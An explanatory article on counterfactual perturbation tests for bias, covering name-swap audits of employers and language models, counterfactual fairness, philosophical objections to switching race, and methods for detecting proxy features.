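# Counterfactual perturbation tests for biased predictions

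## What the test does and where it comes from

A counterfactual perturbation test checks whether a model's predictions about people depend on a characteristic, such as race or sex, that should make no difference. The tester takes an input, changes one feature that signals the characteristic, keeps the rest fixed and compares the two outputs. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications using income, debts and the rest of the form, and the bank approves any application that scores at least 0.60. An applicant named Greg scores 0.62. The tester changes only the first name, to Jamal, and the score falls to 0.55, so the bank would refuse the loan.

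Both forms in that pair had the same income and debts, so a difference in creditworthiness can't explain the drop. But nobody has run Greg's form a second time, and it might score 0.57. Nobody has tried Todd or Darnell either, so the drop could be a response to race, to the social class a name suggests, or to almost any change in the name field. The refusal also depended largely on how close the original score was to the cutoff, since a form that scored 0.80 could lose the same 0.07 and still get the loan. The same swap might also raise the next applicant's score.

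### Terms and notation

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that should not affect a decision for legal or ethical reasons. A *proxy* is a different feature that carries information about the protected attribute. The Alan Turing Institute's *Sensitivity Analysis for Fairness*, a short guide to the technique, lists postcodes, names and places of education as examples, and describes a lending test that changes only the postcode. A *cue* is the signal a test uses to convey the attribute, such as a name, a dialect or an explicit label like "Black woman". A first name that is a proxy in a bank's records can also be used as a cue in a test.

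The *score* is the number the model outputs, and the *decision* is the result of applying a rule to that score, here the cut-off at 0.60. Some models output only a yes or no. A *counterfactual pair* is two inputs intended to differ only in the cue or feature under test. The edit can fail, for example when a reference letter still says "she" after a woman's name has been replaced with a man's.

The notation comes from the statistics of experiments. Write Y(a) for the output when an application carries cue a, and Y(b) for the output when the same application carries cue b. These are its two *potential outcomes*, and the effect of the swap is their difference:

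Y(b) − Y(a)

For the loan score, Y(Jamal) − Y(Greg) = 0.55 − 0.62 = −0.07. For the decision, with approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the difference is 0 − 1 = −1. Averaging the differences over many applications gives the average effect of the swap. This average can mislead because opposite effects cancel. If half the scores rise by 0.07 and half fall by 0.07, the average is zero even though the swap changed every score.

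*An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) traces the idea to Jerzy Neyman's work on agricultural field trials in 1923 and to Donald Rubin, who popularised it in the 1970s. It also describes the fundamental problem of causal inference. A patient either takes the drug or does not, so researchers observe only one of the two outcomes and have to estimate the other from comparable patients. A tester can run a model on both versions of an input and observe both outcomes, which is most of the method's appeal.

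The test, however, compares a model's responses to two pieces of text. A person who had lived as a member of another group might also have had a different school, job and address. *Counterfactual fairness*, a different and harder standard, requires the prediction to stay the same under that larger change. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Instability Floors*, a study of medical language models. They write that swapping a descriptor tests whether the model's output is insensitive to the string.

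### How it differs from comparing groups

The more familiar check compares outcome rates between real groups. New York City's Local Law 144 requires this check for automated hiring tools. An auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects people of each race or sex by the highest group's rate. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths" rule, a ratio of 80 per cent or lower is a warning sign.

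Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, ran both checks on the same 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, rate each applicant from 1 to 5, and then compared how often each group passed. The result depended on the passing score. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants when only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often when a 4 was enough. When a 3 was enough, the groups passed at nearly the same rate. The estimates were imprecise. The main difficulty, though, is that a gap in ratings might reflect real differences between the groups, such as in experience, and a larger sample would not have removed that problem.

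So they made eight versions of each real application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, by changing the name, the pronouns and other details that indicated race or sex. Any systematic difference in scores between versions had to come from those edits. Across eight models of that period, the versions with women's names scored moderately higher than those with men's names, and the versions with minority names generally scored higher than those with White names.

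Swapping names and comparing approval rates between groups can give different results, so neither check can replace the other. If a lender's model never receives names but relies heavily on postcode, swapping names will not change its predictions, even though approval rates for Black and White applicants may be far apart. Gaebler and colleagues found something similar when they removed names and pronouns. The gaps between real groups changed little, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what remained. A model can also lower the score of every applicant with a Black-sounding name and still approve both groups equally often, if the Black applicants in the pool happen to be stronger.

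### The steps of a full test

A thorough test runs roughly as follows.

1. State the claim that the test should support, since "the score responds to names" and "the lender discriminates" need different evidence.
2. Find the features that could carry the protected attribute into the model, including the proxies.
3. Build counterfactual pairs by altering a field in a record or a cue in a text or image, and check that nothing else changed with it.
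4. Where an edit would produce an implausible person, compare real cases that are alike in the respects that matter.
5. Measure how far the output moves, how often the decision changes and which group loses by it.
6. Rerun identical inputs, and make edits that should not matter, to find out how much the output moves anyway.
7. Repeat the test in other formats, such as rating, yes-or-no and ranking.
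8. Judge whether the shift that remains supports the claim from the first step.

Published audits shorten or reorder this procedure. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, presented each medical case under eight patient identities, combining four races and two sexes. They saved every response before scoring it, compared the responses for each identity with those for a White man on the same case and random seed, and then compared the differences with the variation between repeated runs. They also advise using several names per group, because a difference found with a single name could reflect the name rather than the group.

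### From job adverts to language models

The test's design comes from audit studies, which predate the models it is now used on. According to *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered audit studies in the 1970s to see how sellers and landlords treated minority home-seekers. In one audit study the chapter describes, 38 testers followed a script to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships, and Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than White men did. But no two human testers are identical, and they know what the study is about, which may affect how they behave.

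A *correspondence audit* instead sends matched fictitious applications that differ only in a signal of group membership. The best-known is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They sent most adverts four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and in each pair randomly gave one a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. The gap is 3.20 percentage points, or 50 per cent of the lower rate, and Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that eight more years of work experience would raise the callback rate by about as much.

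In the same data, employers treated the two groups alike for 88 per cent of adverts, nearly always by calling nobody. They favoured White names for 8.4 per cent of adverts and Black names for 3.5 per cent. Some employers therefore did prefer the Black-sounding names, and the finding rests on more employers preferring the White-sounding ones.

The résumés sent to any one employer differed in content, so they were not quite the pairs "identical except for the name" that the textbook chapter describes. Randomly assigning the names made the two groups comparable on average. A test on a model, by contrast, can use pairs that differ only in the name.

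Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, usually in four pairs per job, with one Black-sounding and one White-sounding name in each pair. The researchers randomly assigned other traits, such as age and work history, so these also differed within pairs. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with White-sounding names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. The gap is 2.1 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the lower rate. The earlier study found a fairly similar gap in percentage points, but it amounted to 50 per cent of the lower rate. The proportions differ so much mainly because employers in the later study contacted a far larger share of both groups.

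The 2.1-point gap was also spread very unevenly across companies. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. For sex, the average gap was about zero, yet some companies clearly favoured men and others women. This is a real example of the cancelling-out problem from the notation above.

Software engineers arrived at a similar design while working on a different problem. For many programs, nobody can say what the correct output is, but a tester can still say how two outputs should relate. For example, adding a filter to a search should not return more results. Engineers call this metamorphic testing, and Bellibatlu and colleagues use the term for their swaps of patient descriptors. Themis, a tool that applies automated testing to discrimination, belongs to this line of work. Researchers then borrowed the names to test text classifiers. In 2018 Kiritchenko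 and Mohammad examined about two hundred systems that rate the emotional tone of a text. *Testing discrimination in practice* reports that many gave systematically different scores depending on the race or sex that a name in the text suggested.

Language models made it possible to run the résumé test again, with a model in place of the employer. Early work produced collections of test prompts, such as Tamkin and colleagues' DiscrimEval. Later, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) rebuilt the Kline design for fourteen models. Each model received 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, and this time the two profiles in a pair were identical except for the name. Gao and colleagues give the human gap in the Kline experiment as 1.6 points, after adjusting for employer and occupation, while the Kline paper's headline figure is 2.1.

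### What changes when the subject is a model

Researchers can test a model on far more résumés than they can send to employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan took about ten months to send fewer than 5,000 résumés, while a model can process that many in an afternoon.

Researchers testing employers for bias constantly worried about being detected, and Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications so that employers would not notice the pattern. In *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an early audit of ChatGPT, Lippens counted it as an advantage that a model can receive near-identical candidates one after another with no risk that one affects the verdict on the next or that the model detects the experiment. The claim about detection now looks too hopeful. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran gave five recent models the same profile under four different names,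 side by side in one prompt. They then asked an open-ended question about the purpose of the request, and 89 per cent of the answers called it a test of fairness or bias. Models are presumably less likely to recognise the test when they see only one application.

A tester can also check whether the cue conveyed the intended group. Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed passers-by in Chicago about the names but could not ask the employers. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models for each invented applicant's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 per cent of the time.

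Unlike an employer, a model can assess the same résumé twice with no memory of the first time, and its answer may change. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran sixteen invented patient cases ten times each through a medical agent, a language model that works through a case in several stages. The agent's action differed in 8.7 per cent of comparisons between runs of the same case. Some flips in any name-swap test will come from this variation rather than from the name, and the loan example cannot rule it out because it has only one run per name.

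A model may also react to wording that no loan officer would notice, such as a synonym in the instructions. How much this matters is less clear than the warnings suggest. When Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt four ways, the differences between groups barely changed, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect of rewording on the group differences they measured. Those differences are averages over many applications, so individual scores, which would matter to Greg and Jamal, could still vary with the wording. The order of candidates did have an effect. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first helped a candidate by about as much as the largest effect of any group.

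Most tests of language models are less realistic than the field audits, because they examine a prompt the researchers wrote rather than employers' actual decisions about whom to call. Gao and colleagues gave their models the firm, job title, location and date of each posting, plus one candidate profile, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no. A company's own screening system may use different instructions and documents, and a recruiter may overrule it.

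## Choosing the claim the test should support

A tester who sees the bank's score fall when Greg becomes Jamal could make four different claims. The score may depend on the string "Jamal". It may depend on the race the name conveys. The bank's model may give Black applicants lower scores because of other features, such as income or postcode, whatever name is on the form. Or the bank may approve a smaller share of Black applicants than of White ones. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own comparison.

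| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| The output depends on this string | The same input with and without the string, with reruns of each |
| The output depends on the perceived attribute | Many cues for each group, which differ in the group they convey and as little as possible in anything else |
| The output depends on the attribute through its proxies | The person's actual record, and the record that person would have had as a member of the other group |
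| The system produces unequal outcomes | The rates of favourable decisions for real members of each group |

One pair of names can show that swapping those two names changes the score, provided that the score varies less when the same form is rerun. Most people who run these tests want to make a claim about race, which takes more than one pair to support.

### From a name to the race it conveys

A name can belong mostly to one group without readers associating it with that group. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose, 2022) gives the example of Bria and Tamika, from a 2017 survey by Gaddis. Birth records list roughly 80 per cent of the children with either name as Black. Close to 90 per cent of Gaddis's respondents associated Tamika with being Black, but fewer than 30 per cent did so for Bria. Mothers of Brias were also nearly four times as likely as mothers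 of Tamikas to have some college education. A tester who finds no shift in predictions with Bria might therefore only have used a weak cue. A shift with Tamika could be a response to social class, which the tester would still have to rule out.

Bertrand and Mullainathan faced the same problem when they chose names for their résumés. They left out Maurice and Jerome because the people they surveyed did not read them as Black, even though the names were disproportionately common among African Americans (Weinberger, 2023, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*).

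A claim about perceived race therefore needs several names for each group, evidence of what each name conveys, and a way to separate race from class, such as choosing names from both groups that suggest similar schooling. The rest of the application matters too, so it is worth checking what the whole application conveys. Rose suggests that the contrast between an Emily and a Latisha may be much weaker when both have top honours in mathematics from Harvard.

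### Counterfactual fairness

Swapping the name on an application leaves income and postcode unchanged, so it misses any disadvantage that works through them. To catch that disadvantage, a tester has to ask what the whole form would have looked like if the applicant had belonged to another group.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned that question into a definition, and recent work such as *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) still starts from it. Write A for the protected attribute, X for the other things the data record about a person, U for background factors that nobody observes and that neither A nor X causes, and Ŷ for the prediction. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for any person with X = x and A = a,

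P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. The subscript A←a′ means "set A to a′, and let everything that A causes change with it". The part after the vertical bar is the same on both sides because both sides concern the same person, as that person actually is. The definition uses probabilities because the data rarely pin down U exactly.

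Calculating the right-hand side requires a causal model, which has an equation for what determines each observed variable. The calculation has three steps.

1. *Abduction*: infer the background factors U from the person's actual record.
2. *Action*: replace the person's value of A with the new one.
3. *Prediction*: keep U as it was, recompute everything that depends on A, and run the predictor on the result.

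Here is a small example. Let X be a measure of financial strength, and let A be 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that

X = U − 10A

score = 0.5X

so that membership of the group costs a person ten points of X. Someone with A = 1 and X = 40 scores 20. If a tester changes A to 0 and touches nothing else, the score stays at 20, since A doesn't appear in the formula for the score. Carrying the change through gives a different answer. Abduction gives U = 50, because 50 − 10 = 40. Action sets A to 0. Prediction then gives X = 50 and a score of 25. The score is not counterfactually fair, and the person loses five points by it.

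We can repair the score by adding the ten points back, which makes it 0.5(X + 10A). That equals 0.5U, so this person scores 25 in either group, and the new score is counterfactually fair. But if the tester runs the simple test on it, changing A from 1 to 0 and leaving X at 40, the score drops from 25 to 20. The simple test therefore flags this fair score, even though it passed the original unfair one.

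Kusner and colleagues prove a general version of this and illustrate it with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of a certain race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge people of that race. If the relationships are linear, a price fitted to both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because the race term cancels the effect of race on the choice of colour.

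The example also shows why two people with the same record may differ. A person with A = 0 and X = 40 has U = 40, while our person with A = 1 and X = 40 has U = 50, because they reached the same X despite the penalty. Kusner and colleagues state that their definition compares a person with their own counterfactual, which is different from comparing two people who share the same X.

Alvarez and Ruggieri call the two kinds of comparison *ceteris paribus* (all else equal), which changes A and leaves X alone, and *mutatis mutandis*, which also changes whatever needs to change along with A. In the loan example of their *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000. Her male counterpart under the mutatis mutandis comparison earns 50,796 and has a larger bank balance. Alvarez and Ruggieri classify Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment as ceteris paribus,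 and name swaps on language models are also ceteris paribus.

### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

In the original example, everything A does to the score it does through X. That is an *indirect effect*. Suppose the bank's model also takes three points off for group membership itself:

score = 0.5X − 3A

The same person, with A = 1 and X = 40, now scores 17. The test's result depends on which parts of the calculation the change is allowed to affect.

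| What changes | A in the score | X | Score | Change from 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in the score only (direct effect) | 0 | 40 | 20 | +3 |
| X only (indirect effect) | 1 | 50 | 22 | +5 |
| Both (total effect) | 0 | 50 | 25 | +8 |
| A in the score and part of X (path-specific effect) | 0 | 46 | 23 | +6 |

For the last row, suppose that six of the ten lost points come from lower pay for the same work and four from shorter hours, which the tester thinks a lender may take into account. The tester then restores only the six points. A *path-specific effect* counts only some of the routes from A to the score. The direct and indirect effects here add up to the total because the equations are linear. They would not if the penalty for A varied with X.

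A test that edits only the field for A measures the direct effect, which is three points. Whether that is the right number to report depends on what a lender may fairly use, and experiments on the model can't determine that.

Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s are the standard example. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, report that the university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones. The gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to the departments that were harder to get into. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose causal models Kusner and colleagues use, counts only the direct effect of sex as discrimination, which excludes any effect through choice of department. Kusner and colleagues are also willing to exclude that effect, on the ground that applicants chose their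 own departments. Someone who thinks that schools had steered girls away from mathematics could reasonably include it.

In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) propose that a regulator make this judgement openly. A bank would ask the regulator to approve certain inputs, such as salary, as "allowed". The bank's system would pass if changing the sensitive attributes while holding the allowed inputs fixed never altered a decision. They also point out that, although a person's religion largely determines which religious holidays they celebrate, the bank's system may treat the holidays as just another input, scraped from social media. Editing the applicant's recorded religion then won't change the holidays, so a tester who relies on the causal links within the system will miss this proxy and has to look for it separately, as the next section describes.

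### When the causal model is wrong

The counterfactual score of 25 came from an assumed equation in which group membership lowers X by ten points. If it lowers X by four points instead, the same person has U = 44 and a counterfactual score of 22. If it has no effect on X, and the groups differ because something else affects both A and X, the score is 20. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that no such hidden common cause exists, and admit that this assumption is hard to test.

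Better data can narrow the estimate of the penalty's size, but no amount of data would remove all the uncertainty. Suppose that U is spread symmetrically around 60 in both groups. For people with A = 1, the equations X = U − 10 and X = 110 − U both give values of X centred on 50, and they produce exactly the same data. The second equation is odd, since it implies that the people who would do best in one group do worst in the other. Under that equation, our person with X = 40 has U = 70 and would have scored 35 as a member of the other group.

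Nobody would believe the odd equation, because it defies common sense about people, but no dataset could refute it, since each person appears in only one group. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even experimental data, and that such models should count as provisional.

Their own demonstration shows how much this matters. They used records of 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades. In their causal model, they assumed that race, sex and an unobserved quantity, "knowledge", all affect college grades, entrance-exam scores and first-year grades. They also assumed that knowledge is independent of race and sex. When they switched students' race inside this model, the predictions of an ordinary statistical model shifted. The predictions of a model trained without race or sex also shifted, but by less. Switching sex made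 little difference, which they attribute to the weak links they had estimated between sex and the two academic scores. A predictor that used only the inferred knowledge was counterfactually fair by construction, but the typical error rose from 0.873 to 0.929.

All of that holds if the causal model is correct. Someone who believed that worse schools had reduced what some students knew would draw an arrow from race to knowledge, and under that model the predictor would no longer be fair.

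A claim about unequal outcomes avoids these difficulties because it needs only the rates for each group. *Demographic parity* requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. In the example, if U has the same distribution in both groups, so does the repaired score of 0.5U, which then satisfies both demographic parity and counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) treats the two standards as nearly the same, while *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that view. The distinction still matters for a tester because equal rates can hide individual gains and losses that cancel out.

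### Can anyone switch race and keep the rest?

The calculations so far assume that one can change A without changing the person's U. Some philosophers and legal scholars deny that this makes sense for race or sex.

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist, argued this in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). Weinberger retells her example of a society of Royals and Non-Royals. Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and Non-Royals step off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes on pedestrians would miss that people are giving way to Royals, and that the cape only marks who is one. Kohler-Hausmann thinks that race is likewise a position in a social order, so a question about changing one isolated trait isn't a question about race.

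Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a more technical version of this argument against causal diagrams. These diagrams assume *modularity*, meaning that one link can be changed without changing how the others work. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex breaks this assumption, and they compare it to religion. Going to Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what being Catholic is, rather than effects of it. They accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass. But if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, and being Catholic would no longer have the same causal role. Similarly, they say, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what sex means in our society. So in their view, the effect of sex at Berkeley cannot be split into a direct part and a part that runs through choice of department.

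They support this with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people for having attached earlobes would be acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but this would not be the special kind of wrong that sex discrimination is, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. This seems to explain correctly why sex discrimination matters, but it is less clear that it rules out measuring a direct effect. Someone can believe that responding to the word "female" is wrong because of everything associated with the word, and still want to know whether an admissions office responds to it.

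Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would allow us to switch a person's race in a counterfactual. If races don't exist, there is nothing to switch. If race is a social position with a history, they doubt that we can change it separately from that history. The remaining option is that race is a biological trait, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. They also discuss Nora, a Latina applicant who was rejected. They argue that people will disagree about which world where she is not Latina is otherwise most like ours.

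Kasirzadeh and Smart's criticism is partly mistaken because they describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about the person the same, whereas Kusner and colleagues keep only what the attribute does not cause. But Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask how anyone knows what that is, and there is no good answer in the law-school example.

### Replies: perception and bundles

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, had already proposed a way around the problem, which is to ask what would have happened if the decision-maker had perceived a different race. A perception, unlike a race, begins at a particular moment. Greiner's short blog post *Timing Is Everything* puts the start of the "treatment" at the point where the decision-maker first perceives the characteristic. The comparison holds fixed whatever came before that point, such as the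 applicant's schooling, while anything that comes after it may be a result of the perception.

For the loan model, that moment is when the model receives the form. If the model writes a summary of the applicant before giving a score, the tester should let the summary change with the name, because using the same summary for both versions could remove part of the name's effect on the score.

Kusner and colleagues similarly treat changing A as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be possible by itself. They interpret name experiments as changing one aspect of race, the perception of it. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people also disagree about what a perception of race is.

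Sen and Wasow's *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016) describes race as made up of many elements, some of which a researcher can manipulate even though nobody can manipulate the whole. They recommend two designs: exposing people to a racial cue and measuring the response, or studying how one element varies within a single group. Comparing a model's scores for the names Bria and Tamika would be a design of the second kind.

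Weinberger finds both replies incomplete. Perception cannot replace race in every case, because an employer's perception of an applicant has nothing to do with how the applicant got their qualifications. And calling a name one stick in the bundle doesn't explain why researchers choose names so carefully for what they convey about race. He prefers to call the name a signal. A dealer could test whether authenticity raises a painting's price by listing an original as a forgery and seeing what buyers offer, even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original. Similarly, a name swap gives the signal the value it would normally have if the person belonged to the other group, without having to change the person's race.

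He also describes a case where this stops working. After the first American presidential debate of 2016, some academics staged a play in which a man copied Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman copied Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than they had liked the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. People read a smile differently on a man and on a woman, so this reaction may not be evidence that Clinton had escaped sexism. Perhaps the male Clinton should have smiled less, and perhaps his other gestures needed adjusting too. If there is no clear limit to what should be adjusted, it is unclear what the experiment tests.

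In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise the same concern about much simpler cases. Suppose a prosecutor has two files, one for a Black arrestee and one for a white arrestee, neither with any prior arrests. If the prosecutor believes that the police arrest Black people more readily, a clean record is more surprising in the Black arrestee's file. If both arrests also took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the files match more closely on paper, but the prosecutor still reads them differently because the white arrestee is now the unexpected one.

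They conclude that anyone who calls the resulting gap discrimination is also assuming that the prosecutor ought to treat these two files alike, and should state and defend that assumption. They do not conclude that testing is pointless.

### What an edited input can establish

A tester who edits a prompt changes some characters and observes the output, without having to imagine anyone with a different life. The objection does not cast doubt on a claim about how the edit affects the output. The tester can even leave open whether race is a cause at all. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends similar restraint to researchers in general, because race often violates the conditions that causal inference requires.

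The replies seem good enough for claims about perceived race when the input is a short form with one clear cue. The model gets no face or voice, and the tester can read everything it receives. "Perception" here can mean that the model guesses the intended race when asked, and that its scores move in the same direction for many names and for other cues of the same group. If only the names have that effect, Sen and Wasow's approach suggests the more modest claim that the model responds to Black-sounding names. A personal essay or an interview transcript is closer to the debate play. Jokes, hobbies and turns of phrase may read differently under a new name, and the tester has no principled way to decide what to change.

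The point about the two files also applies to models. Gaebler and colleagues found that models gave higher scores to minority names. The models may have treated equal credentials as more impressive in someone who had probably faced more obstacles, much as X = 40 implied a higher U for the person with A = 1. Or training may have led them to favour those groups whatever the credentials. Swapping the names gives the same result in both cases. Someone who thinks equal credentials should always earn equal scores will call it bias in both cases, but others may not.

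The objection most weakens claims about what would have happened to the same person in another group, because these need the full causal model. A tester with access only to the bank's inputs and outputs should probably not make them. The tester can still make a narrower claim about proxies by showing that changing the postcode alone lowers the score and, separately, that postcode carries information about race among the bank's applicants. Neither step requires an assumption about where Greg would have lived had he been Black.

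It helps to write down the claim before running the test, including the cues, applications and output it covers. For the bank, the claim might be that, on these loan forms, Black-sounding names receive lower scores than White-sounding names that suggest the same social class. The tester should also explain why a lender may fairly use the features held fixed, such as income. If that explanation fails, finding no difference between the names is very weak evidence that the bank treats applicants fairly.

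## Finding features that stand in for a protected attribute

Deleting race or sex from a form leaves other fields that carry some of the same information, and it can widen the gap between groups. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, trained a model to predict which pupils would score above average. The model predicted success for 61.0 per cent of boys and 56.6 per cent of girls when sex was an input, and for 64.6 and 53.1 per cent when it was not, even though the girls had the higher average grade. Girls more often went to the school with the lower grades, which pulled their predictions down. Within each school the girls did better than the boys, so a model given the pupils' sex could partly correct for the effect of school.

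In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) tested how well a classifier could predict people's sex after sex and related features were removed from the data. They used Adult, a set of 1994 US census records that researchers use to predict who earns over $50,000. With sex and marital status removed, the classifier was still right about 85 per cent of the time. They then removed age, race and every feature with a correlation above 0.35 with any of these attributes. Six features remained, including occupation and weekly hours, and the classifier was still right about 75 per cent of the time. This is only modestly better than the 68 per cent it would have scored by always guessing "male", but it shows that the six features still carried some information about sex.

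### Proxies that the attribute does not cause

One definition of a proxy covers only features that the protected attribute causes. Chockler and Halpern show that this is too narrow, using the example of the religion of an applicant's parents, which is a good predictor of the applicant's own religion but isn't caused by it. A test that changes only the applicant's religion and everything it causes will miss this proxy.

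Some features reveal a group only in combination. Chockler and Halpern's example is pet ownership and salary. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and half of each group have high salaries. Every man with a high salary owns a pet and no other man does, while half the women at each salary level own a pet. Neither feature alone predicts sex, since 50 men and 50 women own a pet, and 50 of each have a high salary. But an applicant with a high salary and no pet must be a woman.

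One proposal is for a regulator to check whether the other inputs add information about the protected attribute beyond what the allowed inputs, such as salary, already give. In the example, pet ownership would fail this check. The full check covers every combination of inputs. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, many of which will describe too few applicants to support a conclusion. A practical shortcut is to train a classifier to predict the attribute from all the inputs at once, as Cornacchia and colleagues did.

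### Features the model actually uses

A feature can reveal the protected attribute perfectly and still do no harm if the model ignores it. Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with ten invented pupils. The boys play football or basketball and the girls do dance or music, so hobby identifies each pupil's sex exactly. But the model predicts a fail for anyone who went to School 2 or has a low IQ, and a pass for everyone else. It passes two of the five boys and one of the five girls. None of these predictions depends on hobby, and school accounts for all four of the girls' fails.

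A tester who looked only at correlations would have picked out the hobby feature. Goethals and colleagues also apply an older method, which calculates how much of a gap between groups a given feature could explain. By this method, hobby explains the whole gap.

The opposite case doesn't cause proxy bias either. A model may rely heavily on loan size, but if the groups ask for similar amounts, loan size can't by itself act as a proxy for group membership. Proxy bias needs a feature, or a combination of features, that both carries information about the group and affects the prediction. Several methods check for both in tabular models, which take a row of fields as input.

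### Turning a refusal into an approval

For each applicant a model has refused a loan, Cornacchia and colleagues use a program to search for changes to the record that would lead to approval, such as a longer employment contract or a higher income. They then run a second classifier, trained to predict the protected attribute from the same fields, on the original and altered records. If its prediction changes from woman to man, the applicant would have needed a record more typical of a man's to get the loan.

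For each person, the program generates 100 altered records that change the decision. Cornacchia and colleagues calculate the share of these records that the second classifier assigns to the other group. They call this measure Counterfactual Flips, where a "flip" is a change in the inferred group. They then compare the average share for refused women with the average for refused men, and a large difference is a warning sign.

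For seven ordinary models trained on Adult without sex or marital status, the difference was between 67 and 74 percentage points. On the version with only six features, it ranged from 18 to 92 points. The model with the 92-point difference had the smallest gap on a conventional fairness measure, which compares how often the model correctly recognises high earners in each group. So a model can be the worst on one measure and the best on the other.

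The flips may overstate the problem. According to figures from Cornacchia and colleagues, about 85 per cent of the high earners in the Adult dataset are men. Almost any changes that lead the model to predict high income will therefore make a record look more like a man's, even if the model uses only education and hours worked. The method shows that the model relies on features that differ between men and women, but someone still has to judge whether that reliance is acceptable.

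The result also depends on how the program searches. One model, trained to hide sex from its predictions, had a difference of 8 points when the program generated new records and 54 points when it picked real ones from the data.

The second classifier's errors are another weakness. On a German credit data set with 100 people in the test sample, it was right 69 per cent of the time, which matches the share of men and is no better than labelling everyone a man. For two of the lending models, it found no flips among the women. Cornacchia and colleagues attribute this to the weak classifier and the small sample, so the result is not evidence that those models were fair. One of the two still had a difference of 29 points, which would have to come from men whose altered records looked like women's.

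In a companion paper, *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023), Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues start only with people whose group the second classifier predicts correctly. They also add a measure that gives more weight to altered records close to the original. This helps, but the classifier can still be wrong about the altered records, and nobody can check those predictions because the records don't describe real people.

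To find which features are responsible, Cornacchia and colleagues correlate the change in each feature with the change in the estimated probability that the person is a man. In the six-feature version of the Adult dataset, that probability tended to rise with longer working hours and fall with clerical jobs.

### Multiplying two influences

Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, combine the two conditions in a single formula. They also train a second model to infer the protected attribute. For a given person, they calculate how much a small change in each feature would move the prediction, and how much it would move the inferred group. They multiply the two numbers for each feature, ignoring plus and minus signs, and add up the products:

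PS(x) = |∇A(x)| · |∇F(x)|

Here x is the person's record, F is the model under test, A is the model that infers the group, and ∇ stands for the list of influences, one per feature. With invented numbers for a loan applicant, the calculation might look like this:

| Feature | Influence on inferred group | Influence on loan score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Hobby | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
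| Savings | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.46 |

Nearly all of the total comes from postcode. Hobby contributes nothing because the loan model doesn't use it, and savings contribute little because they carry little information about the group.

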